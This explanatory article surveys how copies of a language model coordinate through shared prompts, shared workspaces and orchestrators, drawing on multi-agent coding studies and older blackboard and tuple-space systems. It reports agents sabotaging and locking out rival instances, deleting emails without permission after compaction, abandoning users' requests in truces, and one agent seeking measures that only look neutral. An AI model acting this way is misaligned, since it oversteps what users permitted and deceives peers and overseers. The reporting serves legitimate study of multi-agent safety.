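# Shared memory, common prompts and orchestration as means of keeping AI instances acting in concert

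## Instances, contexts and what acting in concert requires

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, called weights, which any number of computers can load and run at the same time. Each running copy is an *instance*. Software companies and AI laboratories now assign groups of instances to one job, but an instance has no access to what another is doing unless people or software pass the information along. Engineers coordinate instances through common instructions, shared files and databases, the version-control systems that human programmers already use, and central agents that split up a task and collect the results.

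How well these methods work matters beyond programming, because arguments that many copies of one AI could act as a single powerful organization rest on the assumption that the copies can coordinate reliably and with little overhead.

### Same weights, different contexts

The word "copy" can mean several things. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the model, which is an abstract function with a certain architecture and weights, from a physical instance, which is a piece of hardware running that function, and a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. Hardware is a poor basis for counting instances, because successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in different states, and a single chip may serve many conversations in parallel. Below, "instance" therefore means a virtual instance. One instance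 differs from another in its *context*, which is all the text available to it when it produces the next piece of output.

That text comes in *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The network turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Some of these layers, the attention layers, pull in information from earlier positions in the text. The last step yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In symbols,

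$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_1, \dots, x_t$ for the context. Two copies of a model have the same $\theta$. If their contexts differ, so do their probabilities, and they can go on to do quite different things. Even two instances with identical contexts may draw different tokens, and from that point on their contexts differ too.

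Within one instance, earlier text influences later text through many connections. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B predicts the token after position 101, it draws on 64,000 attention links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Separate instances usually exchange information only through written messages and files. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that engineers still lack a principled protocol for one agent to reuse another's cached internal results.

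A model on its own only produces text. To edit a program it needs a *harness*, ordinary software that feeds it context and carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. An instance that works through tools in this way over many steps is an *agent*. Codex treats every query as self-contained, so its harness sends the whole history again each time. The agent's information about the program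 is therefore largely a series of printouts, each correct when the harness made it.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write an agent's choice of action at step $t$ as $\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t})$, where $h_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s own history of actions and observations. Copies of one model with the same tools share the same function $\pi$ and differ only in their histories $h$, which diverge further with every step.

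An agent's history cannot grow forever, because each model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens that one query can use, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Recall gets worse well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that all models retrieve information from their context less accurately as it lengthens, though some decline more gently than others. The common remedy is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the long history with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. An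 agent may therefore act without knowing something it read earlier the same day.

A single instance has what Kim and colleagues call a unified memory stream, in which every step has access to everything before it. A team has to compress its knowledge into messages and loses some of it, a loss they call the "coordination tax". But a single instance works on only one thing at a time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of five independent subtasks. A single agent that does them in order reaches the fifth with leftover material from the other four in its context, while five agents finish sooner and each starts with a clean context. Dividing the work this way becomes harder when the subtasks are not quite independent.

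### Three copies and a renamed function

Suppose three copies of a coding model work on a billing program, each in its own folder, and all three folders began with the same version of the program. The program contains a function, `total_due`, that computes what a customer owes. One copy is cleaning up the code around this function and renames it `balance_due`. Meanwhile, a second copy is writing a feature that emails invoices, and a third is writing one that produces a monthly report. Both features call `total_due`.

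The renaming copy corrects every existing call, and its tests pass. The invoice copy and the report copy read the billing file before the change, so the function is still `total_due` in their contexts and folders, and their tests pass too. When somebody merges the three sets of changes, the merging software looks for lines that two copies have changed differently and finds none. The first attempt to send an invoice then crashes because the program no longer has a function called `total_due`.

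Each copy acted sensibly on the information it had. The invoice copy made a *stale read*, meaning it acted on a version of shared information that had since changed. Nothing in its context indicated the rename, so more intelligence would not have helped it much.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026) tested nearly this case in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. They took 12 helper functions from Django, a framework for building websites, and scripted a change to each: a new name, an extra required argument or a different type of result. An agent running GPT-5.5 then wrote code that called the helper, without seeing the change. The researchers counted a failure only when a test passed with each piece of work alone but failed with the two combined. This happened in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent first received a short message describing the change, the failure did not occur in 89 of 108 runs. In a more artificial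 version of the experiment, messages averaging about 130 tokens cut the mean number of new failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

So the missing information can be tiny. However, Xia and colleagues generated their messages automatically from a finished change they had scripted, so no agent had to work out what to tell whom, or when. Their rates also do not show how often the problem occurs. In 834 runs on pairs of real past changes to Django, they found one case, probably because human developers had made those changes compatible before accepting them.

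A vague warning does not coordinate agents as well as an exact message. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) had one agent rename a field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another wrote code that added up the amounts. With Claude Opus 4.8, none of 15 runs produced working combined code when the agents knew nothing of each other, and none did when the second agent was told that a teammate might be editing the file. All 15 succeeded when a planning program spelled out the new field in advance and merged the rename first. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in three out of five runs with the same help. Muku changed the timing, the content of the message and the order of merging together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

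### What the copies would have to share

The billing copies could share four things: facts about the state of the work, such as the function's current name; the division of labor, such as who may edit the billing file; the plan for how the parts fit together, including names, formats and the order of steps; and the final goal, a billing program that works. A good human team tends to share all four, but a group can share any one of them without the rest.

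*Shared Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Michael Bratman's example of two people who each intend that they paint a house together, though one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. Bratman holds that they do not yet share an intention to paint it. Their plans must mesh, and each must intend that they mesh, so that they will resolve any conflict that arises. Plans that match only by luck do not meet this requirement, but copies of one model may well make the same guess about a name or a format simply because they have the same weights. Such agreement resembles John Searle's example of people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it rains. They converge, but not as a group, and if one ran elsewhere, the others would have no reason to adjust.

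People can divide up a space without a common goal. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Signs and rules keep drivers in ordinary traffic out of each other's way, but nobody would call them a team. Coding agents can end up in a similar position. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same program and let them send each other messages. With most of the 2025 models they tested, the messages clearly reduced merge conflicts, because the agents told each other which lines they were editing. The messages did not significantly increase the share of tasks on which both features worked. In one case, the agents had carefully divided up the lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

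Facts about the work help agents considerably, but they can mislead an agent that does not know what the work was for. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built tasks in which two programmers make separate requests that call for conflicting edits to the same code, though a careful solution can satisfy both. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests in its context succeeded 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, each with one request and no knowledge of the other agent, succeeded 16% of the time. Telling them that a peer existed raised this to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the second agent waited and started from the first one's finished code, success rose to 54%. But when the researchers also showed agents the history of who had edited what, they overwrote their predecessor's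 work in 30% of turnovers, up from 15%. The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own request, found that the edits did not serve it, and replaced them as mistakes.

This behavior changed when each agent knew the other's goal. Mediratta and colleagues gave two parallel agents each other's requests word for word, a message channel and an instruction to solve both problems together. Success reached 56%. The agents named an owner for the contested code in 85% of these conversations. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others, although ownership may also be easier to settle on easier tasks.

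Agents that agree on a plan can still fail to carry it out. When agents could message each other but could not see each other's requests, most conversations about clashing tasks (59%) reached a concrete agreement on names, formats or ownership, yet joint success never rose above 32%. Some pairs agreed on a correct design, but each agent left the merging to the other. Others broke the merge with a trivial difference in variable names or quotation marks. About a third of all messages went unread, and agents read only 21–23% of messages before making their first edit, so they had often started work on a different basis by the time they read the plan.

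An agent may also fail to act on a fact that is in its context. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% of them to what they call failures of expectation, in which one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it were not. They attributed 32% to broken promises and 26% to poor communication. The newer agents that Mediratta and colleagues studied discuss the right things and often try to keep their commitments, so some of these failures seem to reflect weaknesses of older models. But even a more capable agent cannot check its partner's report that a change is in place if it works in a separate folder.

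*Acting in concert* means working toward one goal with beliefs, plans and actions that are compatible, though not necessarily identical. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even if each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. The report copy can do its part without knowing how the program sends invoices, but it does need the function's new name. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) sets a stricter requirement for a true team, whose members must be aware of the state of the group's effort as a whole and care about it. Tracking the whole effort would use up much of an agent's limited context, but nobody can say in advance which small part of it each agent will need.

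Engineers have a few ways of getting that part to them. A *common prompt* puts identical instructions into every instance's context, and could include a rule from the start that no copy may rename a function that others use. A *shared workspace* or *shared memory* is a store outside any one context. The renaming copy could post the new name there, and the others could look it up, provided they look in time and find the current version. An *orchestrator* is an agent or program that assigns the parts of the task and combines the results. It could hold back the invoice and report features until the rename was finished, then pass the new name on to both.

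## Common instructions: what a shared prompt aligns and what it leaves open

A common rule, such as the ban on renaming shared functions, can reach every instance by several routes.

The *system prompt* is text that the harness puts at the start of the context for every query. Developers train their models to follow it over later messages that conflict with it. It usually holds general rules about tools and conduct. Instructions for a particular project are more often in a text file within the project, named AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md, which the harness copies into the context when an agent starts work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects with such a file. An engineer who edits the file changes the instructions of every agent that starts afterward. Agents already at work keep the old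 version in their contexts until the harness reloads the file, so they can make stale reads of the rules as well as of the code.

AI companies also publish long documents on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These work mostly through training. The developer adjusts the weights until the model tends to behave as the document describes, so an instance needs no copy of the text in its context and compaction cannot delete the guidance. But the guidance is the same for every customer and includes nothing about a billing program.

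### Why an identical opening is cheap to serve

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything. For each token, every attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses again when processing later tokens. A token can't use information from later tokens, so its keys and values depend only on the text up to that point. If a thousand prompts open with the same 10,000 tokens, those tokens have the same keys and values in every prompt. A server can compute them once, store them and load them for each new instance, a technique called *prompt caching*.

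Suppose $n$ instances share an opening of $P$ tokens and each has $r$ further tokens of its own. Without a cache, the servers process $n(P + r)$ tokens. Caching the opening reduces this to $P + nr$. For 100 instances with a shared opening of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 further tokens each, the total falls from 1.1 million to 110,000.

Caching saves computation only up to the first difference between two prompts, because a single changed word can alter every key and value after it. Engineers therefore put the common text first and details specific to one instance, such as its name or task, at the end. For the same reason, an agent cannot simply load the keys and values another agent has stored after their contexts diverged. Even with caching, a long common prompt takes up room in every context window, and each new token has to attend to it.

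### What agents do with their instructions

Agents tend to obey these files. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding models on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. They left each file in place, removed it or replaced it with a model-generated one. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not.

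Following the instructions did not make the agents much more successful. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and the generated files lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance. Costs rose by up to 19% with the developers' files and by 23% with the generated ones. Little of this came from reading the files, since the developers' averaged only 641 words. Most of it came from the extra searching, testing and reasoning that the instructions prompted. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise found no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though it could have missed a gain smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the instructions did reduce needless runs of the full test suite.

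For a group, though, the figures for uv may matter more than the success rates. If one agent installs packages with uv and another uses a rival tool, the project can soon have two conflicting package lists. A convention that no test checks does little for a lone agent, but it helps a group because all the members make the same choice. Gloaguen and colleagues could not measure that benefit because each of their agents worked on a separate task.

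Putting every convention into one file does not work well. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a software product with Codex agents, which wrote all of its roughly one million lines of code in five months. The team first tried a single large AGENTS.md. It crowded the task and the code out of the agents' context, agents missed key constraints, and old rules piled up until agents could not tell which still applied. The engineers replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that directs agents to a folder of more detailed documents. A background agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

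That is one team's experience, with no comparison group, but there is experimental evidence that models struggle with many rules at once. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test in which five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, each of which a program could check. At 80 rules, no model produced an essay that followed them all. Compounding could explain much of this, since a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in under 2% of its essays. However, the same collapse appeared when the researchers scored only the five rules that every prompt contained, among them a fixed first word and a ban on exclamation marks, so the added rules seem to have weakened the original ones.

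Errors also compound across instances. Some rules, such as the one against renaming shared functions, protect a group only if every instance follows them. If each of 100 instances independently has a 99% chance of following such a rule, the chance that all of them do is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Copies of one model probably break the rule in the same situations, which would make the true chance higher, but would also mean that when one copy breaks it, many others are likely to do so at the same time.

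### How instructions lose force

An instruction can stay in the context and still lose its influence. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests how well models keep to users' constraints over 50-turn conversations. In one setting, only two models stayed above 70% accuracy throughout, and most of the others were below 60% by the last turn. Users had stated every constraint then in force within the previous 15 turns, so the constraints were still in the models' context windows.

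Agents seem more likely to stop following prohibitions than requirements as their context grows. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), every model followed an instruction to begin each reply with a status label nearly 100% of the time, at every context depth. Compliance with prohibitions fell as the context grew in three of the four models with detailed data. In the two models where the researchers checked the cause, the content of the added text (tool descriptions) accounted for 62–100% of the decline, and its length accounted for the rest. The rule against renaming functions is a prohibition, so a requirement to list every renamed function in a shared file might hold up better. It would also leave a record that other agents could check.

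Agents can ignore even an explicit instruction about a shared file. In one task from *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their contexts grow, an agent was instructed to record its results in an existing table without changing the column names. It made up its own column names without ever opening the table. In a team, any program another agent had written to read that table would have failed.

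A harness that trims everything else to keep instructions prominent may make its agents worse at long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how often agents succeeded at tasks of 2 to 32 steps, with the context left alone, compressed or padded with extra text. Each doubling in the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 when the context was left alone and by about 0.50 when it was compressed. Padding did not significantly change the rate of decline. These figures measure task success, not obedience to rules, but they suggest that a long chain of dependent steps harms performance more than a long context does, and that crude trimming adds to the harm.

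Compaction can remove an instruction altogether. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it received a neutral message such as "continue", and in 30 of the 100 sessions it deleted emails without permission. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. The summaries preserved the task well, so the agent kept working on it without the rule.

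Across a larger set of tests, compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average, though the figure varied with the method and the material. Keeping just the five most recent turns preserved almost none of the constraints that the researchers had inserted near the start, while GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 7% and 98%. More constraints survived when histories were shorter. In one set of conversations, about 90% survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long instead of 100,000.

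Instances in a group compact their contexts at different times and receive different summaries. Two instances that started with the same rule can therefore reach a point where only one still has it, and nothing in either context indicates the difference.

After compaction, a harness can restore the system prompt and AGENTS.md exactly, because it has copies outside the history. A rule that a user gave in conversation exists only in the history, so it must be copied out before compaction. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that keeps a separate list of such rules and attaches it to each summary. More than 90% of constraints then survived, and models complied with them in 93–96% of tests. Even when the researchers restated the rule about emails right after compaction, the agent broke it in 13 of 100 sessions.

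When a written rule proved insufficient, Lopopolo's team took it out of the prompt and turned it into an automated check that rejects any code that breaks it. The error message includes instructions for fixing the problem, so they enter the agent's context just when they are relevant. Such a check works equally well for any number of agents, but only for rules that a program can test.

### Identical agents make identical choices

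Even if every instance follows a shared prompt perfectly, the prompt still leaves open which instance does which task. "Pick the most useful unfinished task" is a reasonable instruction for one agent, but thirty copies that receive it at the same moment are likely to pick the same task.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases of agents making similar choices. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model came online together, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes in version control) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, the researchers asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that could compile its own source code. Agents with similar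 projects ran into similar failures, even though they could message each other.

Computer scientists have studied this problem since long before language models. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic processes in a symmetric network cannot be sure of electing a leader, however long they exchange messages. The argument is easiest to follow for a ring of processes with no names. All of them run the same program, start in the same state $s_0$ and work in step. Suppose they are all in the same state $s_t$ after $t$ rounds. Each then sends the same messages to its neighbors as every other process does, so each also receives the same messages, $m_t$. The next state is

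$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, m_t),$$

and since $f$ and both of its inputs are the same everywhere, so is the result. By induction the processes remain identical forever. If one of them ever declares itself leader, all of them do so in the same round. More rounds of discussion cannot help, and neither can a cleverer program, as long as everyone runs it.

The theorem does not strictly apply to language-model agents, because they normally draw each token at random. But training concentrates the probability on a few answers, so the randomness may do little to make instances choose differently. If an instance chooses option $k$ with probability $p_k$, two instances choose the same option with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. For example, 60% of agents chose "mvp-game-loop", and if each instance chooses it with that probability, two instances will match at least 36% of the time.

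Each remedy removes one of the theorem's assumptions. *Random choice* removes determinism. If two agents each flip a coin and repeat whenever the results match, the chance that they are still tied after $k$ rounds is $2^{-k}$. An ordinary random-number generator is safer for this than asking a model for a random answer, since a model may pick some numbers more often than others, as it does with branch names. *Staggered starts* remove the identical starting state. If an agent that begins a minute later checks for existing branches, it can see that the branch exists and choose other work.

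*Names* or numbers let agents follow the same rule but act differently. If the harness numbers $n$ agents from 0 to $n-1$, the common prompt can say that agent $i$ takes every task whose number $k$ satisfies $k \bmod n = i$. The shared text stays the same, and the cache still works if the agent's number comes at the very end. But all the agents must have the same list of tasks, and if one crashes, nobody does its share. With *assignment*, a person or an orchestrator gives each agent its own task and can adapt the division as work proceeds. Naming roles in advance may not be enough, since prompts that set out teams or appointed a chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's later game-building swarms.

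In *Agents in Games* (2026), an experiment by the startup investor Y Combinator, 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in the video game Minecraft with a single goal, "Build a thriving civilization." They had a directory of agents, a shared computer and private messages. Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point. A hierarchy that followed the order of the directory then solved part of this problem. An agent called Ada became the leader simply because its name came first. Others sent it requests for approval, and in a plan for the whole settlement it told agents to explore farther instead of harvesting the same places.

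Having a leader did not make the civilization thrive. After 22 deaths around the first night, the agents spent much of their time in crowded shelters, rationing food. This caution was probably excessive, since agents who died lost only the equipment they were carrying. Ada reinforced it by telling agents to stop distant scouting and to idle indoors until they received a short task. This was only one run, but it illustrates that an arbitrary way of choosing a leader can settle who leads without ensuring that the leader's plan is good.

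Identical agents can also get in each other's way even when their tasks are the same. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly set up programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking more often is a sensible way for a single agent to get ahead of the others, but when every agent reasons this way, the requests clog the system and nearly all of them fail.

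A common prompt could have helped here, because the agents needed a shared rule more than they needed different roles. Early Ethernet networks had a similar problem, with many machines sending on one cable. After a collision, each machine waited for a random time, chosen from a range that grew with each further collision. The wait had to be random because identical machines that all waited exactly one second would collide again. Anthropic suggests that agents could agree on rules of this kind in a central forum, but adds that the forum's success depends on how people prompt the agents and how inclined the model is to collaborate.

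Identical agents soon start to differ as they work. When 45 of Anthropic's agents searched for security flaws with the same prompt and a shared forum, they specialized in different types of flaw. The symmetry problem is worst at the start of a job, before the agents' contexts have diverged, and it returns whenever many of them meet the same new situation at once.

### One model, three different instructions

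Anthropic also tested the opposite arrangement, giving conflicting instructions to instances that shared the same weights. The researchers started three instances of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). They told each instance to translate the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, into a different programming language. At first, the instances had no information about one another. The researchers observed them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

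All the models the researchers tested quickly took the other agents' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. The researchers sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended: *force* if one agent locked the others out, *passivity* if all but one refused to go on, *truce* if all of them agreed to a resolution, and *not settled* otherwise.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached some settlement within two hours. In truces, agents often recognized that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile, apologized in writing, undid the damage and asked a human to step in.

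The Mythos 5 episodes were less peaceful than the 98% figure suggests. In some, one agent ended the conflict by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action faster. Truces did not always serve the users. In several episodes, the agents held a contest to find out which language ran the program fastest, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, considered which measures would look neutral to the others while favoring its own side.

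Each instance took its goal from its own prompt, not from the weights it shared with the others, so three copies with three different prompts behaved much like rivals. The prompts determined whether the instances had anything to fight over, but the weights affected how the conflict ended, since the same setup produced truces with one model and lockouts with another.

The test was harsh, because no outcome could satisfy all three users. It also leaves open whether instances would behave better if they knew they were copies. An instance that knew this might expect the others to reason as it does, and propose a truce before doing any harm. Anthropic did not report a version in which the three instances also shared a rule for conflicts, such as to stop and ask a person if somebody else is changing the same program. Such a line in the common prompt might have prevented much of the trouble. The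 pairs of agents that Mediratta and colleagues studied did much better once they had each other's requests and an instruction to solve both, though those requests were compatible if the agents took care.

Similar trouble arises in less contrived settings. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba as agents for simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. For agents that shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results, and a common prompt can supply both before work begins. Food orders needed a different fix. Blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than simply running the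 orders again. A common prompt can tell agents to read their messages, but it can't include the contents, because the other agents haven't written them yet.

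## Coordination through a shared workspace: Hearsay-II and stigmergy

Agents produce much of what they need from each other only as they work, so they need a shared place to leave it. Today's shared workspaces for AI agents draw on two older ideas. The *blackboard*, from speech research in the 1970s, is a common store where separate programs post partial results and react to what others have posted. *Stigmergy*, a term from the study of termites, means coordination through traces left in the environment, without direct messages.

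### One sentence on the Hearsay-II blackboard

Hearsay-II was a system at Carnegie Mellon University that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. As Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, speech is ambiguous at every stage. A listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" has four possible versions of a three-word phrase with one word from each pair. Grammar could rule some of them out, but a grammar program needs words as input, and those words remain uncertain until grammar has narrowed them down. This makes it hard to fix the best order of steps in advance.

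The blackboard had levels running from segments of sound through syllables, words and word sequences to phrases. Each entry was a *hypothesis*, such as the claim that the word "by" occupies a certain fifth of a second. Each hypothesis had a start time, an end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The blackboard could hold rival hypotheses about the same stretch of sound at the same time.

Programs called *knowledge sources* wrote these hypotheses. The September 1976 version had 13 of them, each with one specialty, such as finding syllables or checking grammar. Each had a condition, which described when it could contribute, and an action, which made the contribution. Knowledge sources never called each other, and developers could write and test them separately.

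In each cycle, a scheduler ranked all the waiting activities and ran the top one. If that activity changed the blackboard, a monitoring program looked up which knowledge sources were registered for that type of change and queued their condition programs. When a condition program ran, it inspected the blackboard more closely and, if it found suitable hypotheses, queued the matching action.

Erman and colleagues trace this process for the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to speak. The first knowledge sources cut the recording into segments and proposed syllables. The new syllables triggered a program that looked up words containing them. It posted 90 words, only four of them correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". It missed "any" and "Feigenbaum".

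Another knowledge source looked for neighboring words that could belong together and posted four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The scheduler tried "are" first. The grammar allowed 292 words to follow it, and comparing them with the sound eliminated 277. Of the 15 that remained, "Reddy" was rated highest, at 85, while the correct word, "any", was rated 65.

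Hearsay-II's scheduler first tried two of the other starting points, whereas a program that always extended its best guess would have continued with "are Reddy". Extending "eight" produced nothing useful, but extending "and Feldman" did. Of the 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", "Feigenbaum" matched best, with a rating of 80. "Reddy" had a higher rating, but "Feigenbaum" is much longer, and the scheduler favored hypotheses that explained more of the recording.

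The system worked leftward, building "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" and then adding "any". The program that joined words then found "are any" on the blackboard, which had been there unused for a dozen steps, and merged the two fragments into a complete sentence. Another knowledge source deactivated several dozen competing hypotheses. The system tried to extend "are Reddy" and other remaining fragments, failed, and accepted the sentence at step 38.

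The fragment "are any" shows an advantage of the blackboard over direct messages. When the system posted it, no program needed it and no program could have determined where to send it. It became useful only after work on the other end of the sentence had progressed far enough.

Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. In a small test on 23 new sentences, with a single speaker and a restricted grammar, it got the meaning wrong in 9% and at least one word wrong in 19%. An earlier set of knowledge sources, run on the same framework in January 1976 with a vocabulary of just 250 words, had failed on more than 90% of sentences. The designers replaced most of that set within eight months, which would have been harder if the knowledge sources had depended on one another directly.

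### Why the scheduler was the hard part

Nearly every hypothesis on the blackboard made further actions possible, and most of these were unproductive. The system did not have enough computing time to run them all, so before running an action, the scheduler had to estimate its results, judge how they would fit with everything else on the blackboard, and compare the action with all the others in the queue. To allow this, each condition program supplied the hypotheses that had triggered it and a rough description of the changes its action would probably make.

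Good scheduling reduced errors and processing time. In one experiment by Erman and colleagues, the error rate was 29% with the scheduler and 48% when the system ran every triggered action in turn. The scheduler also needed less than half the processing time. In another experiment, starting from the most promising fragments anywhere in the sentence gave an error rate of 33%, compared with 53% for working from left to right.

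But the scheduler was only as good as its ratings. At the level of single words, a correct hypothesis ranked on average between fourth and fifth among about 20 competitors. In earlier versions the scheduler chose freely among actions at this level and below, which did more harm than good. The designers therefore switched to a fixed order there and kept selective scheduling for sequences of words, whose ratings were more reliable. Deciding when to stop the search was also difficult, because the first complete sentence was not always the best and the system could not rule out finding a better one by searching further.

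*The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) separates the general idea from the detailed framework programmers need to build a working system. It illustrates the idea with a group of people assembling a jigsaw puzzle on a large sticky blackboard. Each person watches the board and adds a piece whenever it fits, and the group can finish the puzzle in silence. But if the aisle to the board has room for only one person, somebody has to decide who goes next.

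Corkill's *Blackboard Systems* (1991) gives that decision to a manager, who asks each specialist for a quick estimate of what they would contribute and what resources that would take. Having the specialists share a single piece of chalk would also keep order, but it would favor the fastest over the most useful. The manager should not need the specialists' expertise, because otherwise every new specialist would require a new manager. In recent versions for language models, such as the one in Han and Zhang's *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), the manager can be a language model too.

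A manager has less basis for choosing among copies of one model than among Hearsay-II's programs. A program that finds syllables responds only to new segments of sound, so most events on the blackboard rule out most knowledge sources. Thirty copies of a coding model are all qualified to respond to every event. They can also run at the same time, which relaxes the one-at-a-time limit that Nii's aisle represents. But each copy can fit only part of a large blackboard into its context, so somebody still has to choose what it reads.

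The designers of a competing system at Stanford Research Institute let their programs call each other directly, because they saw "a large potential for mutual guidance" that indirect communication through a blackboard would waste. That system never became fully operational with a large vocabulary, so it remained unclear which approach was better. Hearsay-II's own designers tried moving the inner workings of knowledge sources onto the blackboard too, but the attempts failed or slowed the system intolerably. Most knowledge sources kept their intermediate steps private and posted only results.

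A more serious challenge came from HARPY, another Carnegie Mellon system, which had no blackboard. Its designers compiled the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations into one network of 15,000 nodes, and a simple search found the path that best matched the sound. In the official comparison of 1976, HARPY misunderstood 5% of sentences, fewer than Hearsay-II did, and used about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues attributed this partly to more tuning and better knowledge of how words run together, and partly to HARPY's efficiency, which let it keep more candidates and so discard the right one less often. A blackboard seems worth its overhead mainly when nobody knows the best sequence of steps beforehand. Corkill reports that some developers built an application on a blackboard, learned from it how the problem worked, and found that they no longer needed the blackboard.

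### Linda: a shared store without a scheduler

David Gelernter's programming language Linda (1985) keeps the shared store but drops the scheduler. Programs communicate through a *tuple space*, a pool of short records called tuples. The operation `out` adds a tuple, `read` copies one, and `in` removes one. A program requests a tuple by describing its contents, without naming an address or a sender. If nothing matches, the program waits until something does. The program that wrote a tuple may have finished long before another program takes it.

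Suppose a person puts 30 tasks into the pool with commands such as `out("task", 7, "email invoices")`. Each agent uses `in` to take any tuple that starts with "task". Linda guarantees that only one program can remove a given tuple, so 30 identical agents get 30 different tasks, even if they all ask at the same moment. When there are more tasks than agents, faster agents take more of them, which balances the load without planning.

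The same operation can protect a file. One tuple can stand for the right to edit the billing program from the earlier example and also hold the function's current name. The renaming copy takes the tuple, changes `total_due` to `balance_due`, and puts the tuple back with the new name. The other copies have to wait for the tuple before they edit, so they start with the right name. This works only if every copy follows the convention. An agent that uses `read` and then works for an hour can still act on stale information, and an agent that crashes while holding the tuple leaves the others waiting forever.

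Linda determines which process does a task, but it doesn't rank tasks by importance. If several tuples match a request, the system may return any of them. Hearsay-II could not have worked this way, because choosing arbitrarily among its pending actions would have wasted most of the computation. When 30 independent tasks all need doing, the order hardly matters.

### Traces that are the work and traces that are signals

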